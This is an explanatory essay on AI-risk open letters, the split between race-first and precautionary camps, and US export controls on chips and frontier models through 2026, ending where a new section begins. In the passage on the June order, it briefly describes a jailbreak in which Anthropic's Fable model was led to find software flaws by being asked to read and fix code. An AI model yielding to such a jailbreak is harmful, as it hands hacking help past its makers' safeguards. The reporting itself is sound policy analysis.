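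Fortune (2023) reported that the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the research institute he founded. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also lists Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and engineers from DeepMind among the signatories. The Institute's page has since listed 31,810 signatures.

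Sam Altman did not sign the letter and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Geoffrey Hinton did not sign either. He was still working for Google and avoided criticising any company until he left that spring.

In interviews and questionnaires, 37 expert signatories mostly agreed with the spirit of the letter calling for a pause, but many neither expected nor advocated one. Many were not mainly worried about extinction, and talked about misinformation, job losses and the power of a few companies. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to push regulators to act. Musk, who also signed, founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same year.

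### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence. It says reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when it came out, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

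This time Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, and professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Meyer noted that Musk and Wozniak were missing at first. Meta's leaders were also missing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, only Yann LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

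Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the text short because a longer one can obscure its main message and give people small details to object to. Meyer suspected that the brevity also suited the companies, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. The linguist Emily Bender objected that people should worry about the harm corporations are already doing in the name of AI.

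Meyer's explanation fits the list of names, but so does a less cynical one. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone and that a rival will build it anyway can sincerely sign a statement about the danger but refuse to sign a call for a pause.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

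Unlike the pause letter, the 2025 statement sets no dates and names no existing model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places it between the two texts of 2023 because it asks for more than treating AI risk as a priority but less than an immediate pause. He adds that its loudest critics mostly expect superintelligence to be years away, and that if they are right, a sensible version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

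*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin's press release for the launch, quotes Russell, who signed the statement, as describing it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a generous reading of a text that calls for a "prohibition", although the two conditions do allow for lifting it.

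The signatories were more politically mixed than in 2023. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, but also Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes Bannon and Beck as part of an attempt to reach Trump's supporters while his White House was trying to loosen limits on AI. Nolan (2025) reported that the organisers accused technology companies of pursuing superintelligence without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent.

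Hinton and Bengio signed again. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Almost 65,000 people had signed when it came out, within days of the launch. The statement's site later listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Institute's page of open letters shows 134,015. These two totals may come from different dates. The Institute says it checks signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names before publishing them.

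| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | No | Yes | No |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | No | Yes | No |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | No | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | Yes | No | No |
| Emad Mostaque (Stability AI in 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steve Wozniak | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes | Yes |
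| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023, two months after declining to ask for a pause. They shared Hinton and Bengio's fear, but there is no sign that they ever agreed with them on a remedy, so the last two columns are weak evidence that a coalition broke up between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz thinks many people have become worse on AI risk since 2023, and suggests asking that year's signatories to reaffirm the same sentence. That would be a better test of whether anyone changed their mind than comparing the two columns, because the request would stay the same.

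### Tegmark's two camps

Soon after the launch, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued, based on the signatures, that people who identify with AI safety had increasingly split in two. He made the argument in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), which he posted on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use.

He describes Camp A as wanting to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think somebody will inevitably build superintelligence, so their own company or country should build it first. They blame capitalism, a lack of regulation, China or "Moloch", the forum's nickname for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wants. Camp B does not want to race. Its members expect a race to end in AI that nobody can control, a surveillance state, the loss of human power or extinction.

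Tegmark's Camp A only partly overlaps with the race-first camp. China is only one of the reasons he lists, and the feared rival may be another American company. He also describes only people who already worry about AI safety, which leaves out Marc Andreessen.

According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to support self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for aircraft and restaurants. His model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a medicine off the market until it has been through clinical trials and independent experts have approved it. Under similar rules, he argues, companies would still build powerful AI tools for science and medicine, and countries could still pursue economic and military dominance. Nobody could build superintelligence until it met the safety standards, and experts dispute whether it ever could meet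 them.

The link between camp and policy is loose, which Tegmark acknowledges with the phrase "tends to". Amodei would be in Camp A, yet Anthropic supports transparency rules and safety tests. One commenter thought the FDA was the wrong model and proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes in many countries. That model addresses the race argument more directly, since a national regulator cannot stop a foreign developer.

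Tegmark says he personally invited the heads of all the US frontier AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none accepted. He says this is why the statement "conveniently separates the two groups". But some people who would not sign had reasons unrelated to racing. One commenter had signed the 2023 statement and would happily have signed the first condition of the new one, but objected to the second, which required public support. The commenter argued that seat belts and the smallpox vaccine were also unpopular, and that waiting for public approval would have made the world much worse. Another commenter replied that public support need not mean a referendum, only some way for humanity to have a say.

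### The replies

The LessWrong user Raemon agreed that the distinction was real and important, but feared that naming two groups would harden them and leave less room for nuanced views. The title made this worse by asking readers to pick a side. A commenter who shared this worry cited climate change in the United States, where doubt that humans were causing it grew even as the evidence mounted, because the question had become one of identity. The same commenter wrote that people who favour caution do well in a discussion because they have strong arguments, but would do badly in a fight because they are a minority.

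Others thought the division was overdue. One said the post had ended a confused alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who do not. The user TsviBT objected to treating Camp A's stance as just a view, and compared it to the stance of the statisticians who disputed that smoking causes cancer. Someone else found the climate comparison weak because it uses American party politics to explain an international problem.

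Nobody in the exchange had evidence of how the labels affect people's opinions, so that question remains open. The complaint about the title is easier to judge, because Tegmark could have explained the same disagreement without asking readers which side they were on. His purpose, though, was partly to collect signatures.

Raemon also pointed out that a division into two camps doesn't distinguish "never build superintelligence" from "don't build it until it can be done safely". Several people replied that Tegmark's question is whether to race under present conditions, which both views oppose, so both belong in Camp B and recommend the same things for now. One of them cited the campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI, which disagree about what should follow a moratorium but, at least in PauseAI's view, are on the same team until there is one.

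This answer works only while a moratorium is far off. As another commenter pointed out, someone might want safe superintelligence most of all but still prefer risky superintelligence to none. That person would oppose any measure likely to rule out superintelligence for good. Governments can always lift a ban in principle, but that would not reassure someone who expects them to keep it.

The difference mattered to at least one critic outside the forum, Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser. He called the statement counterproductive but said he would have stayed silent if it had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to the "until" because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed the conditions were a compromise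 to attract people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who recounts the exchange, doubts that Ball would have kept quiet.

### Whether the statement could become law

An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement gave the most detailed legal objection on the forum. The employee wrote that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence and no agreed way to tell work on it from work on AI in general. The employee also argued that a prohibition would probably drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, when safety depends on openness.

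Ball had a related worry about enforcement. He thought that without worldwide coordination, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but he feared that such coordination would mean a global body powerful enough to stop everyone. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan endorsed Ball's criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

Tegmark answered that political will comes first and legal wording later. Campaigners could demand a ban on child labour, he argued, without first defining "child" or "labour", and he said the same of laws against child pornography. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Scott Alexander defended vague statements because they let people discover how many others share a concern and then work out a plan. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing.

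A signatory offered a different defence on LessWrong, denying that the statement required law at all. In 1975 biologists agreed to a moratorium on some recombinant DNA research without any law forcing them to, and space agencies adopted guidelines against contaminating other planets in much the same way. These precedents are useful, but Tegmark describes the members of Camp B as wanting legally binding standards.

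By September 2026 politicians had begun to turn the idea of a ban on superintelligence into bills. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced one on 8 September, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced another in the United States. Miotti heads ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban and has circulated its own draft to congressional offices. So the objection that nobody could write a bill was wrong, but the definition of superintelligence is still unsettled. Miotti uses the term to mean swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. The 2025 statement defines it by ability alone, so a system that outperformed everyone at everything and still obeyed its owners would meet its definition but not Miotti's.

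The statement also does not specify which countries would adopt the prohibition. An American ban and a worldwide ban are very different proposals to anyone worried about China, and signing the statement does not imply support for either one in particular.

### People who support both strategies

One commenter complained that Tegmark had overlooked a third position, which was to seek global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. This position is consistent, because someone who accepts the numbers in the expected-loss example with R at 60 should want a treaty and still tell their own side to keep going until there is one.

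*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark on the same forum, describes two strategies instead of two camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People can support both, and they choose between them mostly by estimating which is more likely to work. The post argues that Plan 1 receives far less money, so even someone who has more hope for Plan 2 may think an extra dollar would do more good if spent on Plan 1.

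Some commenters doubted that many people really hold the middle position. When someone in Tegmark's thread proposed a third group that wants both strategies to have enough resources, another commenter called it "fake", meaning that hardly anyone who claims to belong to it acts accordingly. Somebody else objected that a few insincere members don't make a view fake, and doubted that most members were insincere. A reply to *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that people who have given up on stopping the race, and who trust their own side to be more careful, have a reason to speed their side up, which makes Plan 1 harder.

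A commenter who leaned towards Camp A thought the real problem with Camp B was political. The commenter argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would be far wider than any existing one, and that he had not explained how states would negotiate it while Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening an American ally. A narrower plan, modelled on the New START nuclear treaty or the nuclear deal with Iran, would have been more persuasive to the commenter. But Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, says Xi Jinping personally asked to add an agreement to his last meeting with Joe Biden that neither country would use AI in the command and control of its nuclear weapons. That shows the two governments can agree when both see the danger, but giving up one narrow use of AI is a much smaller concession than giving up superintelligence.

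### Employers, careers, money and friends

The record suggests that what people sign depends a good deal on their employer, not only on their beliefs. Hinton kept his criticism to himself until he left Google. No head of a US frontier company signed in 2025. Few employees would risk as much as Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to give up equity that made up 85 percent of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

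Tegmark nevertheless warns against inferring a person's camp from whether an AI company pays them. He had recently heard from someone at a leading AI company who disagreed with their employer and would have signed, but feared the professional consequences. Such fear makes a list of signatories a poor guide to opinion inside the companies. Tegmark tried to get around this problem by inviting employees to promise to sign if five, ten or some other number of colleagues did too.

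The OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement encouraged colleagues to sign if they wanted to, and expected no harm to come to them. As far as this employee knew, nobody at OpenAI had faced pushback for signing a petition supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Another commenter replied that people may fear how the company will treat dissent later, regardless of how it treats it now. Both could be right, since a colleague's assurance has some value but does not bind management.

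Solid evidence supports Tegmark's side too. DeepMind engineers signed the pause letter, and researchers from four leading companies signed the 2025 statement. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees, including Amodei, signed the July 2026 letter on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes figures showing that by the first evening signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Most employees did not sign, but people who work for the same kind of employer clearly do not behave the same way everywhere. Anthropic may attract more worried people, or its staff may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had.

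A salary from an AI company also does not seem to prevent people from fearing the technology. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, the opposite of what one would expect if pay dulled people's sense of danger. Employment may instead affect which remedy they will support in public, and the July letter asked for much less than a prohibition.

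*Plan 1 and Plan 2* leaves open whether Plan 1 gets little money because Open Philanthropy opposes it or because the foundation is uncomfortable with ideas so far outside mainstream politics. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who shared Tegmark's post complained that most of the movement's money and influence was in Camp A. A reader replied with an informal poll of the forum's users, which had 39 votes. Of these, 13 percent were for never building AGI, 26 percent for some form of pause now, 21 percent for a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred, and only 5 percent for accelerating in a safe American laboratory. The original poster answered that these users did not control the money, and blamed investments in Anthropic. The poll was tiny and its voters were self-selected, but donors and members may well disagree.

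*Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that many people who sincerely work on safety within the race pick up some reluctance to support a halt from colleagues and friends who want status and have talked themselves into believing they must build superintelligence first. One commenter listed ten biases that could push people towards Plan 2, including a desire for wealth, a fear of looking weird in front of friends and a wish to feel important. The commenter suspected that feeling important and in control mattered more than money. The list includes no biases towards a halt, though people who campaign for one also have friends and reputations to protect.

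The same reader had also taken people in the other group through the whole argument that alignment is hard. Many understood every step but were still not convinced, and they seemed sincere. Another commenter had once wanted to build superintelligence "before someone evil" but gave that up after realising how hard alignment was.

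## Export controls on chips and models, 2022 to 2026

The two camps disagree about bans and pauses but have often agreed on chip controls. Most of the best AI chips come from Nvidia, and a government can block shipments of hardware far more easily than the spread of ideas. In the expected-loss example, an effective control lowers q, the chance that the rival is first, without requiring domestic developers to speed up, which is enough reason for the race-first camp to support it. Precautionary advocates can support the same rule because a lead gives American companies room to slow down, although export controls do not require them to do so.

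### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued two rules restricting China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes them as the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China.

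Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits. A year later BIS closed that gap. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, the 2023 rules replaced the limit on how fast chips exchange data with one on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, to catch goods being sent to China through other countries.

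Transformer attributes the policy partly to worry about AGI, and names three ideas that became popular in Washington: "short timelines" (AGI was imminent), "fast takeoffs" (it would arrive suddenly) and decisive strategic advantage. Together they make a strong case for withholding chips. If AGI is a few years off, China has no time to build its own chip industry. If it arrives suddenly, a small lead could decide the outcome, and if the winner's advantage lasts, the loser cannot catch up later. The case is weaker if AGI is further away, because a country with twenty years can learn to make the chips it cannot buy.

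It is doubtful that this reasoning did much to shape the original rules. According to Mondaq, the rules were meant to keep China from acquiring items that could help modernise its military, a purpose that requires no belief in AGI. By Transformer's own chronology, key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the rules. The Transformer article also lists model weights among the items controlled by the 2022 rules, which looks like a mistake, since Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes controls on weights as new in January 2025.

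The January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, fits the AGI explanation much better. In its last days, the Biden administration required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and caps on exports to many other countries. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted open-weight models. A government concerned only with Chinese missiles and supercomputers would have had little reason to impose such broad controls. Axios reporters who spoke to Biden's senior officials that month found that every conversation came back to China.

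### The people and the money

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for China's progress. Transformer reports that the commission recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, more federal research money and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI.

Some of the people who then worked on the controls had connections to research on existential risk. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work to several people who overlapped at the White House's science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked at Schmidt's commission. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan became technology advisers in the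 White House.

Open Philanthropy funded both people who feared losing control of AI and institutions that shaped policy towards China. Besides AI safety research, it funded CSET; RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government; and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and one of Open Philanthropy's founders joined Anthropic in 2025.

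Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder and also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. This gives the article's criticism of the foundation's influence some credibility. But the author also has a thesis to defend, because he or she co-wrote a paper on how the technology industry used the story of a race with China.

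A shared employer or donor is weak evidence of a shared motive. Matheny's background shows that he knew the arguments about existential risk, but the commission had publicly recommended tighter controls because of China, and an official could act on that recommendation without any interest in AGI. A small network also does not explain why the policy has lasted. In late 2025, the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* found broad support for the controls in both parties in Congress.

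### Two essays of 2024

Dario Amodei's widely read 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described a single strategy to address fears of both AI and China. In this "entente", an idea Amodei credited to a draft from RAND, a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to the chips needed to build it. The group would then offer other countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they moved towards liberal democracy. Countries that refused would face a military with far better AI.

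Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, was blunter in "Situational Awareness". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI, thought the free world's survival was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. He also argued that a healthy lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe, whereas a close race would not. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

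The argument about lead time agrees with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team far ahead of its nearest rival can take full safety precautions without losing the race. Both essays recommend that the leader go fast now so that it can slow down later, but neither can guarantee that it will slow down. Competition between American companies would continue even if China fell far behind. Chinese leaders who believed Amodei's forecast would see the entente as an offer to give up their system of government or face a superior army, which would give them a reason to race harder or smuggle chips. His strategy therefore depends heavily on the chip controls working.

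### Selling chips or withholding them

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 split the race-first camp. Its members all still wanted to beat China but no longer agreed on what that meant.

David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, and other officials defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. They did not define it as reaching an imminent AGI first, so they had less reason to keep chips from a customer as large as China. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. Nvidia agreed, as did trade groups that opposed stricter controls. Anthropic, most of the China hawks in Congress, and former officials who had enforced the earlier rules disagreed.

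In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it kept the older restrictions on China and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's, risked breaking American law. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell some chips in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

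The administration did not always side with Nvidia. In November 2025 it blocked the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's newest design that the company had made for Chinese buyers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that the B30A would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. Jensen Huang then told the Financial Times that China "will win" the AI race, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. He blamed Western cynicism, cheap Chinese electricity and the prospect of fifty new regulations from American states.

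A month later Huang met Trump and Republican senators. He said he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first, but that China would no longer accept degraded ones. Within days Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second-best chip, for a 25 percent fee. The Institute for Progress calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there legally. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Trump still withheld, were only about 1.5 times faster than the H200 at training.

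Officials regarded the H200 as a compromise. According to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), they thought selling China nothing would help Huawei. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse H200 licences and began judging applications case by case. By the end of May the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, a figure that counts approvals, not deliveries.

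The case for selling chips to China assumes that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips if they can get them. Beijing has tried to prevent that dependence. It told companies to avoid Nvidia, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that officials would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. If China intends to replace American chips anyway, selling them adds to its computing power now without giving the United States much leverage later. Sacks and Nvidia can answer that the 2022 controls helped create this problem, since Beijing made self-sufficiency a priority after they were imposed, but relaxing the controls would not necessarily reverse that.

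The policy of denying chips to China has also had failures. In an October 2026 report, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies got about 24 percent of their AI computing power by legally renting chips in other countries and another 22 percent from smuggled chips. Controls with such large gaps are a poor test of what strict controls would do. The figures are also evidence against the idea that Huawei was ready to take over the market, because companies with a good domestic substitute would have had little reason to risk smuggling.

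### Chip policy at the end of 2026

The administration has since moved towards denying access. A new BIS rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computing as well as shipments. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its terms. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 H200s. Data centres that already rent out more than this have 90 days to get a licence or stop. The rule exempts systems that only recommend content or products. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

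Enforcement of the controls will matter as much as their wording. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the United States had only eight export-control officers stationed around the world in 2025. That December, one of them went to inspect a company's servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse. According to an indictment, staff showed the officer dummy machines with stickers peeled from the real ones, which had gone to China. The government expects to have 20 officers by the end of 2026. Some people in the industry think the new rule could increase smuggling, because small data centres that lose their Chinese tenants may find it more profitable to sell those tenants the chips.

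A scandal at Nvidia gave the hawks more influence. Prosecutors and Nvidia were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, had diverted any to China, and it emerged that Huang had not disclosed a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia removed him as chief executive and reinstated him 11 days later with Trump's help. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang admitted that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, after years of saying there was no evidence of it. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

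The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by using the race argument against Nvidia, America's biggest chip company. He warned that there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence and that it "is not simply about market share", directly rejecting Sacks's definition (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit.

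For now the US government withholds Nvidia's newest chips from China, licenses the H200 case by case and restricts large-scale renting. Congress may add to these controls through the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which have support in both parties. Nvidia opposed a legal requirement to verify where its chips are. But Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it would make foreign companies that rent out its chips use a tool to verify their location.

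The November rule also repealed the unenforced control on model weights. By then the administration had already used export law against two American models.

### Executive Order 14409 and the June order

The hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview unsettled an administration that had promised not to regulate AI. Officials concerned with national security wanted to see such models early, but others feared reviews would hold back American companies. Trump put off signing an executive order on 21 May, saying he did not want to impede the country's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

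He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It directed agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut as a compromise between the two factions. The director of the National Security Agency designates which models qualify, based on a classified test of hacking ability. The order forbids agencies to treat any of this as a licensing system. Critics cited by the Internet Governance Project doubted that the arrangement was voluntary, since a company that refused might face retaliation. They also objected that the criteria were secret and that there was no right of appeal.

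Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had extra safeguards so that the public could use it. In a letter to Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national anywhere without permission. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality as they logged on, so it switched both models off for everyone.

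Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the directive was prompted by a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Someone had shown the government that Fable would find software flaws if asked to read a particular body of code and fix it. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too, and that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak. It argued that nobody could release a frontier model under the same standard. But it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

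Officials blamed Anthropic for the export controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who thought the company's response to the warnings had damaged the government's trust. Sacks said the company had refused to fix the problem.

It is hard to establish whether the government's main fear was China. Lutnick's letter gave no reason, but Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* notes that the letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (James, 2026) mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. Both details suggest that the government feared a rival.

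Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues instead that the government wanted to stop the release to everybody, Americans included, and used export law because it was available. Axios had quoted an official saying that the administration first asked Anthropic to pause, and that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Protecting American computers from hackers would explain this better than keeping a technology from China, and would also explain why the order covered citizens of friendly countries. Transformer could not rule out a third motive, punishing a company the administration disliked. On the available evidence, the most likely motive seems to be fear of hostile hackers in general, including Chinese ones.

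The government relented in stages. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The word "approve" is odd because the administration's own executive order had ruled out licensing. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and could not easily accept the risk that the government might switch off its products.

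Precautionary advocates had asked for years for a government that could stop a dangerous release. They briefly had one, but it acted on grounds of hacking and national security and without a published standard. Neither the order nor the dispute over the jailbreak dealt with whether the models might act against their makers' intentions.

### The open-weights letter

The June order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Such an order could not recall open-weight models, and by July people in Washington were discussing whether to ban them. Several Chinese companies had just released strong open-weight models, and American executives were privately accusing Chinese developers of copying their companies' models.

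On 24 July Huang published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", asking Washington not to restrict or ban open-weight models. The Internet Governance Project reports that more than 100 companies signed it, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. Anthropic did not sign it. Huang argued that America needs an open ecosystem in order to lead, the same reasoning he and Sacks had applied to chips. Giving models away is a good way to win if winning means having the most users, but not if it means having an ability that China lacks, because China can use the published weights too. On this point the hawks again share an interest with people who worry that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is public.

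### Whether the security framing lowers standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race makes AI less safe. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and criticise both AI companies and AI safety organisations.

Their argument starts with risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped set them for nuclear power during the Cold War. He proposed that nuclear power should never expose a person to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and that designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. Starr thought engineers should measure the risk and let society decide, through its democratic institutions, how much to accept.

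No one has settled on such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that technologists have set their own, and have used China and speculative existential risks to justify rushing unreliable systems into military use. They add that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering without keeping their strict meaning. If they are right, the race could defeat its own purpose, because an adversary could exploit the faults in a hastily adopted system.

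The Cold War comparison shows that a country can compete with a rival and still set strict limits. It is weaker evidence about armed forces, since Starr's figures were for power stations and the race was in weapons. The criticism of people who fear extinction is also too broad, since MIRI wants a worldwide halt, which is unlikely to speed up military adoption. Precautionary advocates can also reply that engineers have no experience from which to calculate an annual death rate for superintelligence, so a threshold like Starr's would not be enough to show that it was safe.

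In June 2026, concern about national security made the government stricter about who could use a model. Although the administration was hostile to regulation, it arranged early access to the most capable models and then forced one off the market over a jailbreak that its maker considered trivial.

Restricting exports has not made the government stricter about its own use of AI. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk", also citing national security.

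## The China argument against state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

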